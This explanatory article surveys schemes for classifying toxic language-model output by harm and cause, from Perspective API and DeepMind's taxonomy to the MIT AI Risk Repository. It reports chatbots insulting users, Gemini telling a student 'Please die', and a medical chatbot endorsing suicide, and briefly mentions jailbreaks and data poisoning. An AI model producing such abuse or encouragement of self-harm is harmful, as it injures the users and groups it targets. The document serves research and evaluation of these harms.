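# Classifying toxic content generated by language models by cause and harm type

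## What counts as toxic output, and what a classification records

Toxic content is hateful, abusive, violent, sexual or otherwise harmful text that language models sometimes produce. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue a piece of text, and a chatbot is a language model set up to answer messages. Researchers, governments and companies classify toxic outputs to help developers decide what to test for before release, and to help people investigating complaints work out what went wrong and who could have stopped it.

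At the start of January 2026, a user asked Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, for help with some code. According to The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026), the user said that Yuanbao replied "Get lost" and called one request "dumb". Tencent apologised. In a statement printed by EyeShenzhen (2026), the company said that it had checked the log, that the user had done nothing to trigger the reply, and that no employee had typed it.

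Classifying this event requires identifying the kind of harm and its cause. The harm seems easy to classify, since the reply was an insult. Tencent attributed the reply to a rare model malfunction, but that description fits almost any unwanted output and doesn't establish whether the fault lay in the training, the instructions or the conversation.

### Harm, hazard and incident

A harm type is the kind of damage or offensive content recorded, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a model's tendency to produce threats, whether or not it has hurt anyone. An incident is a reported event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did.

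Definitions of an AI incident differ on borderline cases. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an AI incident as an event that leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. Near misses are also hazards under this definition, though many incident databases would log them as incidents. Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health and hate speech as a breach of fundamental rights. The threshold for an incident is low. The OECD's incident monitor, in *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* (2026), lists the rude replies about code as a full incident because the insults harmed the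 user directly. Perset and Aranda reserve the term "serious incident" for deaths and comparable damage.

A failure mode is a way in which a system, its makers or its users cause harm. For example, a filter might catch a slur in English but miss it in Hindi. A cause label is the entry in a classification scheme that names what produced the output, such as "training data" or "malicious user". The label is someone's judgment about the actual failure mode, often based on a news story or a company's apology, and it can be wrong.

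Toxic output can also harm different people. In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan that he was "a burden on society" and ended with "Please die", as CBS News reported in *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. According to Vice, his last message had been a true-or-false homework question about grandparents who head households. Here the user was the victim. If a user instead asks for a joke about an ethnic group and gets one, the user is content, but the joke harms the group, even if none of its members are in the conversation. If the user then posts the joke on a forum, it reaches third parties, including members of the group and possibly children or people looking for encouragement to violence. A single sentence can harm the user, the group and third parties in turn, but a record with only one field for "harm" will usually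 include only the harm that somebody complained about.

### A vocabulary made for human posts

Language-model research took the word "toxic", and its classes of toxic content, from content moderation, the work of deciding which posts and comments a website should remove. *A Unified Typology of Harmful Content* (Banko, MacKeen and Ray, 2020) aims to merge the many overlapping lists of classes then in use. It starts from the published rules of six platforms (Discord, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Twitter and YouTube) and adds a United Nations human rights treaty, proposals from civil society groups, and advice from health bodies such as the American Association of Suicidology. The resulting typology has four main categories.

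| Main category | What it covers | Types within it |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and Harassment | Abuse of a specific person or group | Doxing (publishing private data), identity attack, identity misrepresentation, insult, sexual aggression, threat of violence |
| Self-Inflicted Harm | Physical or psychological harm to oneself | Eating disorder promotion, self-harm |
| Ideological Harm | Beliefs whose spread may damage society over time | Extremism, terrorism and organized crime; misinformation |
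| Exploitation | Seeking gain by harming others financially, sexually or physically | Adult sexual services, child sexual abuse material, scams |

Banko and colleagues objected to using "toxic" as a core definition because people who label text, professionally or for research, interpret such adjectives differently. They cite a well-known set of comments labelled for toxicity, with ten raters for each label, where agreement was only 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Reliable data should reach at least 0.80, and 0.667 is the lowest defensible limit. In another project, annotators who used an eleven-point definition of racist and sexist attacks reached 0.84 on a related measure, Cohen's kappa. The tasks differed, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to support the case for written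 criteria.

Using finer classes does not remove disagreement. *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* (2021) surveyed 17,280 people, who disagreed in some way about 85 percent of the comments they rated. Even when everyone agreed that a comment was toxic, they could disagree about whether it was a threat or an insult.

The typology handles the Yuanbao case well. Banko and colleagues define an insult as name-calling or mockery of someone taking part in the conversation, and they never count it as severe. Gemini's message is a "threat of violence", a category that includes calling for someone's death and encouraging suicide, but its severity is harder to judge. Banko and colleagues treat a passive wish for misfortune as mild and anything that could end in death as severe, and "Please die" has elements of both. Their other criteria are whether the abuser means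 to carry out the threat in person and whether the target could credibly believe it. These questions are sensible for a stranger on Reddit but have no clear answer for a chatbot.

A larger gap is that the typology has no category for cause. It did not need one, because a person wrote the post and the moderator's job was to decide what to do about it. When a language model writes the text, identifying its source means examining the model's training, instructions and input.

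### What a toxicity score measures

Moderators could not read everything, so software took over part of the sorting. The most influential tool was Perspective API, from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. (An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another.) Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, trace it to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women who had been targets of Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. The aim was to keep people from being driven out of conversations, and Perspective API's page, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, still defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive someone out of the conversation.

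The score comes from a model trained to predict paid raters' toxicity ratings from a comment's wording. The raters read each comment without the surrounding conversation. Given a new text, the model returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and further scores for attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. According to Jigsaw's documentation, as a user quotes it on GitHub, a score of 0.8 for the comment "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. The score therefore does not measure severity, and a crude insult that everybody notices can score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss.

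Researchers disagree about whether a Perspective score is even a good probability. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, an early and widely used test of toxic output from language models, Gehman and colleagues (2020) wrote that the scores could be read as probabilities because Perspective's makers had calibrated them. They counted a text as toxic if it scored above 0.5. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) disagree, pointing out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, a proportion not found in any real collection.

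Suppose a score of 0.8 is exactly right for the half-and-half dataset, meaning the odds that a comment is toxic are 4 to 1. In a forum where one comment in twenty is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. If toxic comments are worded alike in both places, the same score now gives odds of 4 to 19, a probability of about 17 percent. Hartmann and colleagues therefore have the better argument on this point: the score ranks texts by how likely readers are to object, but the probability that a given score corresponds to changes with the collection.

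They list other faults that bear on any study of model output:

- The published definition asks for rudeness and a likely departure, while the raters' instructions accepted either one.
- In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.
- An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 where the same insult in English scored 0.97.
- Jigsaw retrained the model without marking versions. When other researchers rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* texts on a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49 percent, though not a word of the texts had changed.

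The definition also fits chatbots poorly. Polite, well-organised advice on how to starve oneself would not drive anyone from a discussion, but it belongs under Self-Inflicted Harm in Banko and colleagues' typology.

These faults spread because developers used Perspective both to filter training data and to evaluate models. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 29 used it for filtering and 61 used it to grade models or test them for weaknesses. When developers use the same tool for both, they cannot tell from the grades what the filter wrongly removed.

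Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's final day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw says it is ending the service because AI has advanced and demand for a stand-alone tool has fallen. After that date, nobody will be able to rerun older studies with Perspective, although Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text.

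### Where toxic text can enter

A toxicity score describes the text alone. Explaining where the text came from means following a chatbot's reply from the beginning.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model reads an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts each next word well. The web contains abuse, so the model learns how people phrase abuse and what tends to come before it. Developers can remove the worst text beforehand, but Perspective flags African-American English and writing by and about gay and transgender people too often, so a filter built on it also removes harmless language.

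In fine-tuning, the next stage, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it helpful and polite. The model can learn hostility from bad examples at this stage, and later fine-tuning for another purpose can weaken restraint it learned in an earlier round.

The remaining causes of toxic output arise when somebody uses the product. The deployer, the organisation that offers the model to users, writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before any user input. An instruction to be provocative can change the tone of every answer. The model may also receive other text, such as search results, an uploaded document or earlier turns of the conversation, and abusive wording in any of these can carry over into the reply. The user's own message may be innocent, or it may be adversarial prompting, which is input written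 to make a model produce what its makers meant to prevent.

Finally, many products pass the reply through a filter, a separate program that blocks text it recognises as harmful. A missing or failed filter is a different kind of cause because it explains why the text reached a reader but not why it was written.

Several of these routes nearly always act together. A model chooses each word from probabilities that depend on both its weights and all the text in front of it, so the chance of a reply is P(reply | context, weights). Pretraining and fine-tuning set the weights, while the system prompt, the surrounding text and the user's message make up the context. Suppose a user goads a chatbot into a slur. Nobody would have read it if the model had never learned the slur, the user had asked for something else, or a filter had caught the answer. What the model learned, what the user asked and the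 failure to filter the answer are all causes in the ordinary sense, but if a scheme has room for only one label, the labeller has to choose among them. Researchers can measure how much each route contributes by running experiments that change one and hold the others still, but they can't measure it from a single logged event.

Chance also makes it harder to infer a cause from a single event. *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (TechNode, 2026) reports that Tencent attributed the January replies to a low-probability error in generating the text. That is plausible. If one reply in a million is abusive, a chatbot that sends ten million replies a day will send about ten abusive ones daily, with no change in its training or instructions. But Tencent did not say what made such an error possible or determined how likely it was.

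It happened again six weeks later, on Chinese New Year's Eve. A man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive picture, revised his request several times, and got an image in which an obscenity about his mother had replaced the greeting. This time Tencent blamed abnormal outputs during "multi-turn interactions" (TechNode, *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user*, 2026). That explanation is more specific than "malfunction" because it points to the surrounding conversation. But it is also compatible with obscene training data and with a filter that did not check the words inside an image, so a database editor with only the news story could defend any of the three labels.

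## DeepMind's taxonomy of language model risks and later academic schemes

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes 21 risks in six areas. Unlike the typology of Banko and colleagues, it gives a cause for each area, in a sentence called a "mechanism" that explains how that kind of harm comes about. The mechanism works as a cause label, but because it covers a whole area, anyone who files an output under that area also assigns it a cause, perhaps without checking what actually caused it.

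The team revised the catalogue twice. *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) was a shorter version, presented at a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) merged it with other researchers' lists and extended it to images, audio and video. The domain list of the MIT AI Risk Repository grew out of this work, and a later study of logged incidents reused the "Representation and Toxicity" category.

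| Subject | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and toxic text | Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity | Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion | Representation and Toxicity Harms |
| Name of the toxic risk within that area | Toxic language | Hate speech and offensive language | Toxic content |
| Private or dangerous information | Information Hazards | Information Hazards | Information and Safety Harms |
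| False information | Misinformation Harms | Misinformation Harms | Misinformation Harms |
| Deliberate harm by people | Malicious Uses | Malicious Uses | Malicious Use |
| Effects of conversation on users | Human-Computer Interaction Harms | Human-Computer Interaction Harms | Human Autonomy and Integrity Harms |
| Jobs, access and the environment | Automation, Access, and Environmental Harms | Environmental and Socioeconomic Harms | Socioeconomic and Environmental Harms |

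### Observed and anticipated risks

DeepMind researchers developed the taxonomy between autumn 2020 and summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT popularized chatbots. They collected risks from research in AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender studies, from civil society reports and from the news, and added some from their own experience. The 2022 version describes workshops in which DeepMind researchers tried to foresee risks, followed by a literature review to find any they had missed. The 2023 version had the more modest aim of providing common headings for sorting existing safety tests, and was not presented as new research.

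Much of the list came from foresight, so readers need to know which risks had already appeared. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated". In 2022, they discussed the evidence and possible remedies for each observed risk, and covered the anticipated risks briefly in separate subsections. Toxic language was labelled "observed" from the start. All four malicious uses were labelled "anticipated" in 2021, but six months later one of them, cheaper disinformation, was listed as observed.

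Little had happened between the 2021 and 2022 versions to justify the change. The 2022 paper cites a student whose blog post, written with OpenAI's model GPT-3, passed as human work, and tests in which people could not tell machine-written fake news from fake news written by humans, but both examples were already in the 2021 version. The 2022 paper counts a risk as observed once there is evidence of it in language models, and a demonstration is enough. Many of its observed risks would therefore be hazards rather than incidents under the OECD's definitions.

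The 2023 version marks single examples, rather than whole risks, as real or expected. Under toxic content, it marks the entry on child abuse imagery as a real-world case and the entry on descriptions of gruesome acts as an expected one. This is more useful for comparing the catalogue with a record of incidents, because one risk can have both kinds of example.

### Training data as the mechanism

In the 2021 version, toxic text is in the same risk area as stereotypes, norms that exclude people (such as defining a family as a married man and woman with children), and poorer performance for some languages and groups. In this account, all four arise from the model "accurately reflecting natural speech", including the unjust and toxic tendencies in its training data, rather than from a modelling error.

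The mathematics in the 2022 version explains why. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

p(w₁, …, w_T) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

Training adjusts the model to make the texts in its training data more probable. Suppose 2 out of every 100 continuations of a certain opening in those texts are abusive. A model that has learned this pattern perfectly, and picks words directly from the learned probabilities, will continue the opening with abuse about 2 times in 100. To lower this rate, developers have to change the data, train the model towards a further goal, or restrict how it picks words. The rate can also be higher than in the data, because models sometimes exaggerate a small bias.

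The account suits the raw models of 2021 better than today's chatbots, which have had several rounds of further training meant to suppress abuse. It explains how a chatbot learned an insult, but not why the chatbot used it in a particular reply despite that training. Anyone applying the scheme to Yuanbao's replies about code would list the cause as training data, whatever the log showed.

The definition of toxic content also changed between versions. The 2021 definition includes threats, insults, incitement, sexually explicit content and demeaning language. The 2022 definition omits the last two and adds language that causes "justified offence", so anyone applying it must decide whether the offended person had good reason. The 2023 definition covers content that "violates community standards", with gore and child sexual abuse material among the examples. Classification then depends on website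 rules, which were also the starting point for the moderators' typologies.

None of the three papers lists encouragement of self-harm as an example of toxic text. In 2021 and 2022, Weidinger and colleagues put it under misinformation, citing a medical chatbot built on GPT-3. When doctors testing the chatbot asked whether an invented patient should kill themselves, it replied, "I think you should." The 2023 paper's example, an assistant that persuades someone to harm themselves, comes under persuasion and manipulation. Gemini's "Please die" could therefore be classed as abuse in the first risk area, as bad advice under misinformation, or as manipulation. Under the 2021 mechanisms, classing it as bad advice instead of abuse would also change the stated cause from toxic training data to a model that assigns high probability to poor information.

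### One hateful paragraph, two areas

The taxonomy's central distinction is between toxic text that arises in ordinary use and harm that occurs because people intentionally use the model to cause it. The 2021 version illustrates each with an invented example. In the example of toxic language, a user asks what to do tomorrow and gets slurs in reply. In the example of disinformation, a user asks for an article accusing the vice president of running a child pornography ring, and the model writes it.

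The same text can fall into different risk areas depending on its cause. A chatbot might produce a paragraph that calls an ethnic group vermin and urges readers to drive its members out of town. If the paragraph appears in an answer to a pupil who asked about the history of her neighbourhood, it belongs in the first area, with training data as its cause. But if a man who runs a network of fake accounts asks for such a text and posts the identical paragraph under local news stories, he is the cause and the text belongs under Malicious Uses.

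Separating harms that arise in ordinary use from those caused by deliberate misuse is useful because they call for different remedies. Weidinger and colleagues list cleaner training data, fine-tuning, output filters, changes to how the model picks words, and careful prompts as remedies for hate speech in ordinary use. For disinformation, they mainly propose limiting who can use the model and monitoring what people do with it. Closing a malicious user's account does not protect other users from hate speech that the model produces in ordinary use.

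But the man's copy has no obvious place among the four malicious uses listed in 2021, which are disinformation, fraud, code for attacks or weapons, and surveillance or censorship. The list does not include hate speech or harassment. The nearest entry is disinformation, which includes an experiment in which GPT-3 imitated the writing of violent far-right communities. The fit is loose because a hateful paragraph need not contain a false statement of fact. The 2023 list drops surveillance and adds defamation, which covers lies about a person but not abuse of a group.

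Both mechanisms also apply to the man's copy. He asked for the paragraph, and the model could supply it because it had learned how such paragraphs are written. The taxonomy's own evidence doesn't separate the two mechanisms either. To show that hate speech is a risk in its own right, the 2022 version quotes a finding that it was "straightforward to get Gopher to generate toxic or harmful statements" (Gopher was DeepMind's own model). This finding describes how easily people can obtain toxic text by trying. Child abuse imagery, which the 2023 version classifies as toxic content, is also usually generated at a user's request.

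The distinction depends on the user's intention, which is also hard to determine. A researcher who needs hateful text to train a hate speech detector might send the same request as the man with the false accounts. Weidinger and colleagues accept that telling them apart may require knowledge of the user that a company cannot get, or cannot get without invading privacy. Whether the same paragraph is counted as a toxic output will then depend on somebody's guess about the person who asked for it.

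Later researchers adopted both the split and the headings. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), a dataset for testing language models' safeguards, keeps the first five areas and repeats their mechanisms almost word for word.

### Six characteristics of harmful text

A different approach is to leave the cause aside and describe the harm more exactly. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, did this for people who design benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. Ten of the twelve authors had also worked on the taxonomy. They propose six characteristics that a designer should settle before measuring anything:

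- The harm definition is the real effect on people that the test's numbers stand in for. A designer who writes only "toxicity" or "bias" has not yet said what the test should catch.
- Harm can lie in representation, allocation or capability. Representational harm demeans or stereotypes people because of their identity. Allocational harm gives them less than a fair share of jobs, loans or services. Capability fairness means that the model works equally well for different groups, or that any difference is justified.
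- An instance harm comes from one output, such as a slur. A distributional harm appears only across many: "he was a doctor" hurts nobody, but a model that makes nearly every doctor a man has a bias.
- Context is textual, applied or social. The sentence "They should all be killed" sounds murderous alone and harmless after a complaint about computer experiments with a bug in them. The purpose of the product matters as well, and so do the language, culture and history of the people using it.
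- The harm recipient may be the subject of the text, its reader, the person who appears to have written it, or society in general.
- Demographic groups are the sections of the population that the harm affects. They can be hard to detect in a text, since a phrase like "international bankers" can refer to Jews without naming them.

For the two copies of the hateful paragraph, these questions show similarities and a difference that are not visible from the taxonomy's two areas. Both copies are instance harms that demean the same group, and that group is the subject of both. But only one pupil, who may belong to the group herself, reads one copy, while everyone who follows the local news reads the other. None of the six characteristics records why the model wrote the text. Textual context comes closest, because it includes the prompt. The list also omits severity and frequency, which Rauh and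 colleagues attribute to wanting a short list that applies to many kinds of harm.

They then sorted 17 existing benchmarks by these characteristics. Only four covered instance harms, which include slurs and threats. None measured allocational harm directly, most used short texts, and all were in English. In all but three, the subject of the text was among those harmed. A model could therefore do well on most of these benchmarks and still insult users during long conversations.

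Rauh and colleagues also examined Perspective API, the scoring tool that many of the benchmarks used. They found that it addresses harm to the reader, whereas most benchmarks assess whether a text harms the people it describes.

Perspective also had to balance protecting people from abuse against protecting their freedom to speak. A language model has no such freedom to protect, so a standard lenient enough for human commenters may be too lenient for a model. Readers may also accept a reclaimed slur from a member of the group that reclaimed it, but a model cannot be a member, even if its output says otherwise.

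Perspective's toxicity scores also showed signs of being unreliable. Perspective was trained partly on comments from the *New York Times* website and Wikipedia. When DeepMind's researchers ran it on Gopher's training data, books had a higher average toxicity score than news or Wikipedia articles. Books may contain more abuse, but they are also much less like the comments Perspective was trained on, and Rauh and colleagues doubt that its scores mean much for text so different in length, topic and style. They recommend that researchers define toxicity for their own setting, starting with the question "toxic according to who?"

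### Sorting by stage of a model's life

In *LLM Harms* (LLM stands for "large language model"), Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025) return to causes but look for them along a timeline. They searched for work published from January 2021 to June 2025, screened 1,986 records along with 24 hand-picked papers, and kept 200. They coded each one for the type of harm, its severity, how common it was and what remedies the paper claimed. They also interviewed ten safety engineers and policymakers. The review covers text models with at least 7 billion parameters (weights).

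The result has five categories:

| Category | Examples | Where toxic text comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | Privacy breaches in training data, energy use, badly paid labelling work | Hate speech in text collected from the web |
| Direct output | Bias, toxic or false content, factual errors | Toxic and harmful content |
| Misuse and malicious application | Fraud, cheating, attacks on security and privacy | Hate speech, harassment and extremist material made on purpose |
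| Societal and systemic | Job losses, unequal access, manipulation of elections | Damage to public debate |
| Downstream application | Errors in medicine, law, finance and education | No separate entry |

This corrects one fault in the DeepMind taxonomy by explicitly listing deliberate hate speech and harassment under misuse. The case of the man with the false accounts now has a category that fits it.

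The line between ordinary use and misuse is also unclear. Chen and colleagues cite studies under direct output in which role-play prompts got past profanity filters, and others in which jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) produced hateful slogans in several languages. Both look like adversarial prompting, and the misuse category also covers jailbreaks.

The five categories aren't really stages either. Pre-deployment is a period of time, but direct output and misuse both happen while people are using the model, and they differ in the user's motive. Societal harm differs from the other categories in scale, and downstream harm differs in setting. The review could not test whether these were the right divisions, because it based its search phrases on them. For direct output, for instance, one search paired "toxic content" with "ChatGPT". The 200 papers show what researchers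 have written under each heading, but different headings would have brought in different papers.

The categories overlap considerably. The review roughly estimates that 60 percent of its papers deal with direct output, 50 percent with malicious use and security, 30 percent with effects on society and 25 percent with downstream harms. These shares total 165 percent even without pre-deployment, so many papers must belong to at least two categories. Elsewhere, the review mentions forty studies on direct output and thirty on misuse, which are only 20 and 15 percent of the 200. These smaller numbers may count only each paper's main subject. Either way, the size of a category depends heavily on whether a paper can be counted in more than one.

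Chen and colleagues also conclude that slurs and other blatant abuse have become rarer in mainstream models since 2021, while subtler stereotypes persist at about the same rate. They credit the decline to better filtering and training. If they are right, a growing share of the remaining harm is distributional, and a scheme that classifies each output separately will miss it.

### Who can act

Sorting by stage or mechanism is useful because it shows who can address each problem. The people who choose and clean training data can correct faults in it. A deployer can add a filter or rewrite the system prompt, and whoever controls access to the model can block a user who keeps asking for hate speech. A label such as "identity attack" doesn't show which of them should act. Weidinger and colleagues use this reasoning to assign much of the responsibility to the organisations that train models, since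 few outsiders can inspect a raw model and some faults are easier to correct early.

One output can still belong to several stages. The hateful paragraph began as abuse on the web, which falls under pre-deployment. The model reproduced it, a user asked for it, and it damaged a public debate once posted, so four of the five categories in *LLM Harms* apply to a single text. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the groups of harms "layer rather than replace one another". *LAAF* (2026), a framework for assigning accountability in products built on language models, uses the same five groups and calls them "interdependent rather than sequential". Because harms build up, it argues for holding people accountable across the whole life of a model instead of at one point.

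Weidinger and colleagues warned in 2021 that the origin of a risk is only a partial guide to the remedy, and that a fix further along can be easier than one at the source. A deployer who had no part in choosing the training data can block a toxic paragraph the same day, while retraining the model without the offending text could take months. An investigator handling a complaint may therefore need to start with someone other than whoever introduced the problem. A record meant to show who can act needs room for more than one stage, and a separate entry for the person best placed to prevent a recurrence.

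## The MIT AI Risk Repository, which codes cause and harm separately

The DeepMind taxonomy and *LLM Harms* build part of the explanation for a harm into its category. The AI Risk Repository, a free public database maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, records cause and harm in separate fields. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) explain that they copied the risks, with quotations and page numbers, from other people's published classifications. The database's percentages therefore reflect what authors write about, not how often chatbots abuse people.

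### Building the database

In April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched for English-language documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. The search, citation tracking and experts' suggestions produced 17,288 documents. Software ranked these by likely relevance, and two researchers screened 7,945 of them, stopping when they no longer found relevant ones. They read 91 in full and kept 43. The team has since added 31 more, drawing on suggestions from experts and the public.

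The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) gives the dates of the four versions so far. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues describe the latest version in their March 2026 journal article, *The AI risk repository*.

| Version | Released | Documents | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 777 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 56 | More than 1,000 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 |

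The selection rules affect how much toxic content the database contains. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about a single kind of risk, so a paper entirely about toxic text does not qualify. They also counted successive editions of a classification as separate documents, so a republished idea counts more than once. The database includes all three DeepMind papers, for example, and two editions of a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes tests for AI systems.

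Slattery and colleagues needed two taxonomies because the documents did not fit into one. Some documents sorted risks by how, when or why they arise, and others by the damage. A broad category such as "Diffusion of responsibility" has no counterpart in a list that contains "Noisy Training Data". They built each taxonomy by trying an existing scheme on a batch of entries and changing it wherever entries did not fit. They started from Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016) for causes and from the 2022 DeepMind taxonomy for harms.

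The AI Risk Repository describes the DeepMind papers as lists of harms that do not explore causes. This is not quite fair, since Weidinger and colleagues gave a mechanism for every area. The repository kept most of the headings but dropped the mechanisms. The heading "Hate speech and offensive language" became "Offensive content" and then "Exposure to toxic content".

### Three codes for cause

The Causal Taxonomy's three codes are entity, intent and timing. For each code, a coder picks exactly one of three levels, two definite and one "Other".

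| Code | Level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | People's decisions or actions cause the risk, for example by choosing poor training data or misusing a system |
| | AI | An AI system's decisions or actions cause it, for example by generating harmful content |
| | Other | The source is ambiguous or, in the 2026 wording, the risk arises from people and AI interacting |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal |
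| | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal |
| | Other | The author does not make the intention clear, or describes both kinds |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before end users have the product |
| | Post-deployment | The risk occurs once they have it |
| | Other | The risk occurs in both periods, or the author gives no time |

This allows 27 combinations. The AI Incident Database, a public log of harm involving AI, uses the same codes for reported events.

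The Domain Taxonomy sorts harms into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Toxic content is in the domain called "Discrimination and toxicity", beside unfair discrimination and unequal performance across groups. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the subdomain "Exposure to toxic content" covers AI "exposing users to harmful, abusive, unsafe or inappropriate content". The AI may create or describe such content, give advice or encourage action. The examples are hate speech, violence, extremism, illegal acts and child sexual abuse material, together with content that breaks community norms, such as profanity, inflammatory political speech and pornography. (The website and the paper number some subdomains differently, so the names are a safer guide than the numbers.)

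Gemini's "Please die" clearly fits under "encouraging action", whereas it had no clear place in the DeepMind papers. The word "users" excludes people who are demeaned by a joke but are not in the conversation. Their injury fits better under unfair discrimination.

### How authors explain toxic content

In the 2025 version, toxic content accounts for 8 percent of the risks that the team could assign to a domain. Only "Lack of capability or robustness", at 9 percent, has a larger share. But toxic content appears in 33 percent of the documents, compared with 63 percent for unfair discrimination, which accounts for 6 percent of the risks.

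The difference comes from how finely the documents divide the subject. The team assigned 1,409 of the 1,612 risks to a domain, so 8 percent is about 113 entries. These come from 21 documents, an average of more than five each. Unfair discrimination has about 85 entries from some 40 documents, an average of roughly two each. A document that lists hate speech, violent crime and sexual content separately adds three entries instead of the one it would add by listing "harmful content". The 8 percent therefore partly measures how long the documents' lists are.

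Slattery and colleagues crossed the two taxonomies to see how these authors explain toxic output. The table uses the 2025 figures to compare toxic content with all the risks that the team could code for cause.

| Code | Level | Toxic content | All risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | 11% | 39% |
| | AI | 82% | 41% |
| | Other | 8% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | 11% | 34% |
| | Unintentional | 26% | 35% |
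| | Other | 64% | 31% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | 6% | 13% |
| | Post-deployment | 88% | 62% |
| | Other | 6% | 25% |

(Some groups add up to 101 percent because of rounding.) The totals for all risks changed little in the 2026 version, in which Slattery and colleagues attributed 42 percent of risks to AI and 38 percent to humans. The timing figures did not change.

Entries in the toxic content subdomain mostly describe content that an AI system produces after release, with no stated intent. The repository codes 55 percent of entries as caused by AI with intent "Other", 21 percent as caused by AI unintentionally, and 6 percent as caused by AI intentionally. It codes about 12 percent as caused by people, split almost evenly between deliberate acts and accidents, with a few unclear.

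The high share for AI follows largely from the definitions. The repository gives "generating harmful content" as an example of an AI action, so a description of a model generating slurs will normally get the AI code. The high share for post-deployment also follows largely from the definitions, because users can see toxic output only once they have the product.

Intent is harder to predict from the definitions, and it differs between toxic content and false information. Authors attribute 90 percent of the risks of false or misleading information to the AI and describe 71 percent of those risks as unintentional. Intent is unclear for only 20 percent of them, compared with 64 percent of toxic content risks. Authors usually present a chatbot's factual errors as accidents, but they often list "hate speech" without saying whether they mean a model that produces it without being asked or a person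 who asks for it.

Benchmarks partly explain why many entries don't specify intent, since a benchmark can list kinds of harmful text without explaining how the text comes about. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes entries from the database, displays 50 of its toxic-content entries with their codes for intent and timing. Of the 49 with a code for intent, 34 (69 percent) are coded "Other". Fifteen of those 34 come from the two editions of the MLCommons benchmark. Without them, the share falls to 19 out of 34, or 56 percent. These numbers are only a rough guide, since PromptRiskDB counts 63 entries in the subdomain, far fewer than the 113 or so that the 2025 percentages imply.

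### Coding two entries

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* describes a risk caused by training data, which PromptRiskDB reproduces as *Risks from data (Risks of improper content and poisoning in training data)*. The framework warns that if the data include illegal or harmful material, "the output may include harmful content like illegal, malicious, or extreme information". It adds that attackers may poison the data by tampering with them.

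The entity is whoever causes the risk. The code here is "Human", because people collect training data and tamper with them, and the definition of "Human" mentions choosing poor training data. The intent code is "Other", because the passage covers both a company that carelessly gathers bad data without expecting the result and an attacker who does expect it. The timing is "Pre-deployment", because the faulty data enter before release. The entry mentions false, biased and copyright-infringing material as well as extreme content, and poisoning is also a security problem, but the rules allow only one harm subdomain, and the team chose toxic content.

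PromptRiskDB's *Harmful Content* reproduces an entry that describes "generating unethical, fraudulent, toxic, violent, pornographic, or other harmful content" as a leading concern with language models and image generators. The entry's opening names no human actor, and generating harmful content is the standard example of an AI action, so the cause best fits the definition of "AI". The output reaches people using the product, and the recorded timing is "Post-deployment".

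Intent is harder to code. The passage's opening gives no purpose, which suggests "Other", but the next sentence is about intentionally creating disinformation and deepfakes. The passage comes from Hagendorff's *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (2024), and PromptRiskDB lists that document's toxic-content entry as "Intentional". That code is defensible, but it depends on a sentence about disinformation, which has its own subdomain. Relying on that sentence also makes the entity less certain, because those who intentionally create deepfakes are human.

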